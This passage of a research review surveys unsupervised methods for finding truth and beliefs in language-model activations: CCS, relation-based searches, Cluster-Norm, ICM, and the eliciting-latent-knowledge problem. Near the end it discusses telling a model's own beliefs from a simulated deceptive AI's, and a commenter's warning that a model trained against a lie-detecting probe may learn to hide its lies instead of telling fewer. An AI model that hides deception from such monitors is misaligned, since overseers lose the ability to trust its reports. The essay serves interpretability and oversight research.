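| CCS trained on single answers | 75.9 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
| CCS trained on "and" | 60.5 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 57.9 |
| CCS trained on "or" | 71.9 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Supervised, trained on the same kind | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
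| Random probe | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 55.1 |

The supervised probes scored about 97% on all three kinds of item, so Burns's worry does not seem to apply to these two models. CCS did much worse, even on single answers. On Llama 2, probes trained on single answers classified conjunctions better than probes trained on conjunctions did. This suggests that the model represents whether a conjunction is true, but that pairs of conjunctions work poorly for a CCS search. "Or" was the hardest case for both models, perhaps because "A or B" is ambiguous in English about whether both can be true.

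These probes used the ordinary CCS loss, which has no term for how a compound relates to its parts. *CCS on compound sentences* suggests adding the penalty $[t(A \wedge B) - t(A)\,t(B)]^2$ in future work. The product rule behind this penalty is correct for values of 0 and 1, but for probabilities it holds only if A and B are independent, and two answers to the same question usually aren't. A probe that outputs 0.5 for A and for B and 0.25 for $A \wedge B$ would also make the penalty zero.

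In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on simple labelled statements and tested them on other logical forms. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in four topics for Llama-3.1-8B and in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative and negated statements also succeeded on conjunctions and disjunctions, though results for disjunctions were weaker in three topics.

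A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, and the ranking of statements does not show whether the probe's values add up as probabilities should. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the models, because more capable models did better and the type of probe hardly mattered. The training data may also have contributed. Schouten and Bloem found separate directions for whether a statement is true and whether it would be true without "not". The two always agree in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can learn either one. Some models may lack a single truth direction that satisfies even negation coherence on such data, and adding relations to the search would not help in that case.

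Neither experiment added relations between compounds and their parts to the loss, so neither tested Hänni's main proposal for truth.

### Values, plans, directions and conserved quantities

For concepts other than truth, the post mostly proposes relations without giving results, except for syntax. An older paper, *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, uses sets of sentences that share a structure but differ in their words, instead of contrast pairs. Hänni notes that the resulting representations captured some syntactic properties better than a baseline did.

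One proposal is to look inside a game-playing network for its estimate of how good a position is. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a natural relation is that a position's values for the two players are opposite:

$$v_{\text{one player}}(s) = -\,v_{\text{opponent}}(s)$$

Won positions should also get 1, and the values should vary between positions. Any odd function of the true value, meaning one with $h(-v) = -h(v)$, also meets these conditions if it maps 1 to 1. Cubing, for example, turns 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.125 and −0.125. Hänni suggests a calibration test to catch this, in which positions with feature values between −0.2 and −0.1 should have an average result close to −0.15. CCS has the same weakness. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.99 and 0.01 preserves negation coherence and lowers the confidence loss, so a low CCS loss is no evidence that the outputs are accurate probabilities.

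A second relation might reveal whether an agent plans by search. An agent that compares several options and picks the best should value its current situation as highly as the best option:

$$v(s) = \max_a\, v(s_a)$$

Here $s_a$ is the situation after taking option $a$. Hänni proposes trying this on an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, and hopes that locating the agent's search would make it possible to redirect the search towards another goal. But an accurate estimate of value satisfies the equation even if the agent learned it from experience and never compares options. To show that the agent searches, one would need to find separate values for the options in its activations while it is still in the current situation. Any increasing function of the value also satisfies the equation, since it doesn't change which option is best.

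For an image model, the proposed concept is a sense of direction. When someone rotates a picture by an angle $\alpha$, the feature should turn by the same angle:

$$d(\text{picture rotated by } \alpha) = d(\text{picture}) + \alpha$$

The feature takes values on a circle, so a single linear direction in the activations cannot represent it. Hänni would test the relation on randomly chosen rotations and thinks stretching or shearing the picture could also work. Many features satisfy this relation, because the direction of gravity, the direction of the light and the tilt of the longest edge all rotate with the picture. Adding a fixed angle to any of them gives another solution.

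A network trained to simulate physics offers a better check, because physicists already know what the search ought to find. Energy, momentum and charge stay constant as an isolated system evolves but differ between systems. Hänni would therefore look for several uncorrelated features with

$$f(\text{state now}) = f(\text{state later})$$

and high variance across random states. Hänni suspects that the search would return mixtures, since energy plus twice the momentum is conserved as well. In that case it might still identify the space of features that the familiar quantities span. Linear mixtures are not the only problem, because the square of the energy is also constant.

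### Preferences and utilities

The most ambitious proposals concern what a model wants. A lottery, in decision theory, is a set of outcomes with probabilities. Hänni imagines a model that considers two lotteries, and a feature $f(L,M)$ that is −1 if it prefers the first and 1 if it prefers the second. The relations come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational preferences between lotteries. Reversing the order of the lotteries should turn −1 into 1. Preferences should be transitive, which Hänni would express in the same way as modus ponens. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery $N$ should not change which one the model prefers, so the loss includes

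$$-f(L,M)\; f\big(pL+(1-p)N,\; pM+(1-p)N\big)$$

This is negative when the two preferences agree and positive when they conflict.

Another option is to look for the utilities themselves. The utility of a mixed lottery should be the weighted average of the utilities of its parts:

$$u\big(pL + (1-p)M\big) = p\,u(L) + (1-p)\,u(M)$$

If the model assigns utility 0 to winning nothing and 10 to winning a holiday, it should assign 5 to a coin toss between them. Hänni thought it reasonable to look for a direction in GPT-4 that represents the expected value of a money lottery.

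Both versions have the same loophole, because the expectation of any quantity satisfies these relations. A feature that tracks the expected number of apples in a lottery averages correctly over mixtures, and ranking lotteries by expected apples obeys every axiom, whether or not the model cares about apples. The axioms guarantee that preferences correspond to some utility function but do not restrict which one. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model so that its own preferences become more prominent in the activations. That might help the search find them, but the relations would still not distinguish them from a ranking by apples.

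Requiring a relation between utilities and choices would exclude more of these rivals. In what Hänni calls "the hyperoptimistic limit", someone has solved decision theory and can write down how beliefs and goals should fit together, for example through expected utility maximization. The search would then look for both at once. A count of apples would fail unless the model's choices favoured apples. But this search assumes the model chooses according to the theory, and if it doesn't, there may be no features that fit.

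## Whether the search finds what the model knows

The expected number of apples satisfies the same relations as utility, so a search based on those relations could find either one. CCS has a similar but wider loophole. Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

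### Arbitrary properties with zero loss

Let $h(q)$ be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. The choice can be completely arbitrary, such as 1 for every question with an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's final answer is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which equals $h(q)$. This probe answers "Yes" to "Are cats birds?" because the question has twelve letters.

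A second theorem covers probes whose loss is above zero. CCS computes the loss for each pair separately, and swapping a pair's two outputs reverses the answer without changing the loss. So for any probe and any list of answers, one can construct another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers, by swapping the outputs wherever the original probe's answer differs from the list.

Both theorems show only that such probes exist. These probes may not be linear, and even if they are, training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the loss gives no reason to expect truth in particular, so the result depends on which features are easy to find in the activations.

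Hänni's larger contrast tuples would weaken the result somewhat. The swap works because no statement appears in more than one pair. Once the loss also includes "P and Q", changing the answer for P can require changing another answer, though the answers for unrelated statements can still be changed independently.

### Distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using film reviews and the language model Chinchilla-70B. Each text contained a review and ended by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of the texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the texts for the other half, then trained CCS from 50 random starting points.

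Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. Many of the probes instead predicted with 100% accuracy which word the text ended in. Two simpler unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and the variant from the 2022 paper that follows the largest differences within pairs, also found the words. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information about sentiment.

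Real datasets rarely contain anything like "Banana", so the next test used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end, rather than what Alice believes.

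In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the text in question, but its examples showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. This result is less secure because a later attempt to reproduce it failed on three other models.

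Scott Emmons had already argued in May 2023 that CCS owes its accuracy more to the contrast pairs than to its loss, since the variant without the loss had done almost as well in 2022. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agree on more answers than their accuracies alone would predict, which they take as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect.

That goes slightly too far, because the simpler variant also uses negation coherence. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two members along some direction, after the means have gone. The variance of their difference is

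$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

The first two terms are large when the members lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) derive this in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* to explain why CCS favours prominent features. The derivation also suggests that pairing each statement with its negation and looking for the biggest difference already uses the relation. In Hänni's framework, the choice of tuples would then matter at least as much as the exact form of the loss.

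### Normalizing within clusters

It is odd that "Banana" distracts CCS, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same output and violates consistency. Laurito and colleagues, including Hänni, attribute this to directions that represent a combination of two features, here the label and the last word.

Suppose "positive, Shed" and "negative, Banana" lie at +1 along such a direction, while "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" lie at −1. Then the two texts in every pair lie on opposite sides, as consistency requires. The usual normalization does not remove this direction, because half of the "positive" texts lie at +1 and half at −1, so their mean is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing.

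Cluster-Norm instead subtracts the means within groups. It averages the two activation vectors of each pair, sorts the averages into clusters, and normalizes the "positive" and "negative" texts of each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Shed" texts, every "positive" text in it lies at +1 and their mean is also +1, so the subtraction leaves 0 and removes the distraction before the search begins.

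The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the model Mistral-7B. The last two rows use true and false claims, many of them common misconceptions. The "professor" prompt presents the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith.

| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Variant without the loss | Variant with Cluster-Norm | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
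| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster-Norm recovers much of the accuracy lost to the random words. It does not remove the effect of the professor, whose presence raises accuracy by about ten points or more with or without clustering. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge it simulates for a character.

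The correct answer also has the same form as the distraction, since whether "positive" is the right label depends on a combination of the label and the review's sentiment. If the clustering happened to separate good reviews from bad ones, the subtraction would also remove the truth. The method therefore needs the averaged vectors to carry no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but say it needs more investigation.

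Cluster-Norm did less well in a later test by Canavan and colleagues, giving no appreciable improvement over the original normalization. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems and mentioned that a professor had given a particular answer, which was right only half the time. One possible reason for the result is that the professor's answer is a different number in each problem, so the distraction has no fixed wording for the clustering to detect.

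### Telling the model's beliefs from someone else's

Removing every distraction of this kind would not solve the central problem of ELK. A person fooled by a doctored video of the vault has false but coherent beliefs. If the model has a feature that represents those beliefs, that feature satisfies the laws of logic and probability as well as the model's own beliefs do. Adding more logical constraints to the search would exclude a simulation of someone who contradicts themselves, but not of someone who is consistently mistaken.

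Burns had proposed an answer in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, a December 2022 post that accompanied the CCS paper. Burns argued that a future model should represent only a few truth-like features consistently, because it would often be useful to track whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so. A researcher could list these features by running the search repeatedly and requiring each new result to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If one of them is the model's own belief, a little more information would identify it. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that needing even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not change much.

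Those bits need not come from labels. On questions too hard for any human, a feature for human belief should be near 0.5, while a feature for a superhuman model's belief should be close to 0 or 1. Burns credits this test to Beth Barnes. Burns suggests another test for a model that also represents what a deceptive AI would say. A simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones.

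Barnes's test is hard to combine with CCS, because the confidence term pushes every candidate away from 0.5, which would hide the difference the test depends on. The test also relies on the rival feature representing the beliefs of a human who knows the limits of human knowledge. A feature for a dogmatic person's beliefs would give confident answers to hard questions too.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A commenter on Burns's post gave a more extreme argument, in which a model stores each of $d$ facts in its own dimension, with a true statement at one end and its negation at the other. Any direction that combines all the dimensions with weights of +1 or −1 then gives opposite values to every statement and its negation.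 There are $2^d$ such directions, which is 8 for three facts and $2^{100}$ for 100. The commenter did not expect a real model to store facts one by one, but thought it might store them in groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. The number of directions would then grow exponentially with the number of groups.

Another reader replied that a network cannot compute exponentially many features, since its number of parameters limits how much it can represent. Both claims can be right, because the limit applies to what Hänni calls features, which the model itself uses, while the exponential count applies to prefeatures, which the search runs over.

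There is some evidence that many directions work almost as well as the first one CCS finds. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all previous ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Since combinations of these directions often work as well, Roger estimates that choosing among them takes at least 20 bits of information.

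A CCS author replied that the number of different answer lists matters more than the number of directions. This seems fair, because two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of questions can disagree on at most 17% of them, so the probes give largely the same answers on these datasets. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and the average false statement, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to chance. The 20 probes may therefore all be picking up parts of one signal. But the datasets consist of questions humans can answer, where human belief and truth mostly coincide. The probes could still disagree on questions where belief and truth differ, which are the ones ELK is about.

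Experiments on the models of the time may not have been able to show whether the search finds what a model knows or what humans believe. Burns guessed that these models represented roughly what a human would call true and nothing beyond it. If he was right, a search in such a model could find only what humans believe.

Another objection is that if the model represents truth as a linear direction, an ordinary supervised probe with a penalty on complexity should also find it, because reading off that direction is much simpler than working out which answer would look true to a person. The commenter who raised this thought that unsupervised methods were mainly useful as a check, and that the main question was whether truth stays simple to read in models that understand things humans don't. The commenter put the chance that it does at better than even, at least for some time past human level.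 Burns put it at 75–80%, mostly because a suitable prompt or a change to the training might make truth simple to read.

The last objection is about training a model against the probe. Burns was willing to rely on structure that networks happen to have, such as linear directions for useful features. Another commenter warned that a method built on such structure probably won't keep working under optimization. If developers penalize a model whenever the probe flags a lie, the model may learn to represent lies differently instead of telling fewer of them. Burns agreed that the proposal was not robust enough for this, but thought that reading the beliefs of a model not trained against the probe would still solve a large part of the problem.

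### Coherent labels without a probe

Later work has moved the search from activations to labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), with Burns and Roger among the authors. ICM looks for a set of labels $y_i$ for the examples $x_i$ that scores well on

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

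The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can predict each label from the others. $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true". $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and the contradiction count.

The algorithm usually starts with eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the result if the score goes up. Early on, it sometimes also keeps a result that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

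The contradictions have the same role as Hänni's relations. Mutual predictability serves to keep the concept natural for the model, whereas Hänni relies on the simplicity of the probe for this. The table compares percentage accuracy on three tasks.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
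| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The external labels are the correct answers for the first two tasks and the judgements of single human annotators for the third. ICM nearly matches the correct answers and beats the annotators. Its labels also work better than equally accurate labels with random errors, which suggests that its mistakes reflect the model's understanding of the task.

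One experiment comes close to a test for ELK. Given two blog posts, the model had to pick the one written by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time, matching the accuracy of training on the true answers. If the search had found what the annotators would say, it should have scored around 60%. So a search for coherence can return answers more accurate than human judgement, at least when nothing in the prompt makes human judgement prominent.

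Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the search's success, and suggest that it enforces forms of consistency too complicated to write down as rules. Removing the logical relations lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On Alpaca they were essential, but only because the search otherwise almost always gave every example the same label. These results count somewhat against Hänni's hope that a list of explicit relations could single out a concept, though the rules in these experiments were very simple.

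*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods raise accuracy. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers. The most coherent set of answers is then the one with the shortest description, where length is measured using the pretrained model. Preferring short descriptions prevents overfitting, and a pretrained model is a good measure because it has learned from so much data. This explains why coherent answers are often right. The theory is less reassuring about ELK, because much of that data is human writing, and a widespread human mistake may also have a short description.

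ICM fails when nothing prompts the model to use the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, asked only which poem was better, and got results no better than chance. The harder case is when the model has the right concept but another is more prominent. Canavan and colleagues tested this in 2026 with probes and several kinds of prompting, including a method similar to ICM that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples.

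Mentioning the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Odd punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. This fits the idea that more prominent distractions lower accuracy more. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many probes, which did not do reliably well on the other tests.

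Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all the unsupervised ones were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths. This counts against Barnes's test, which treats confidence on questions that humans cannot settle as a sign of the model's own knowledge.
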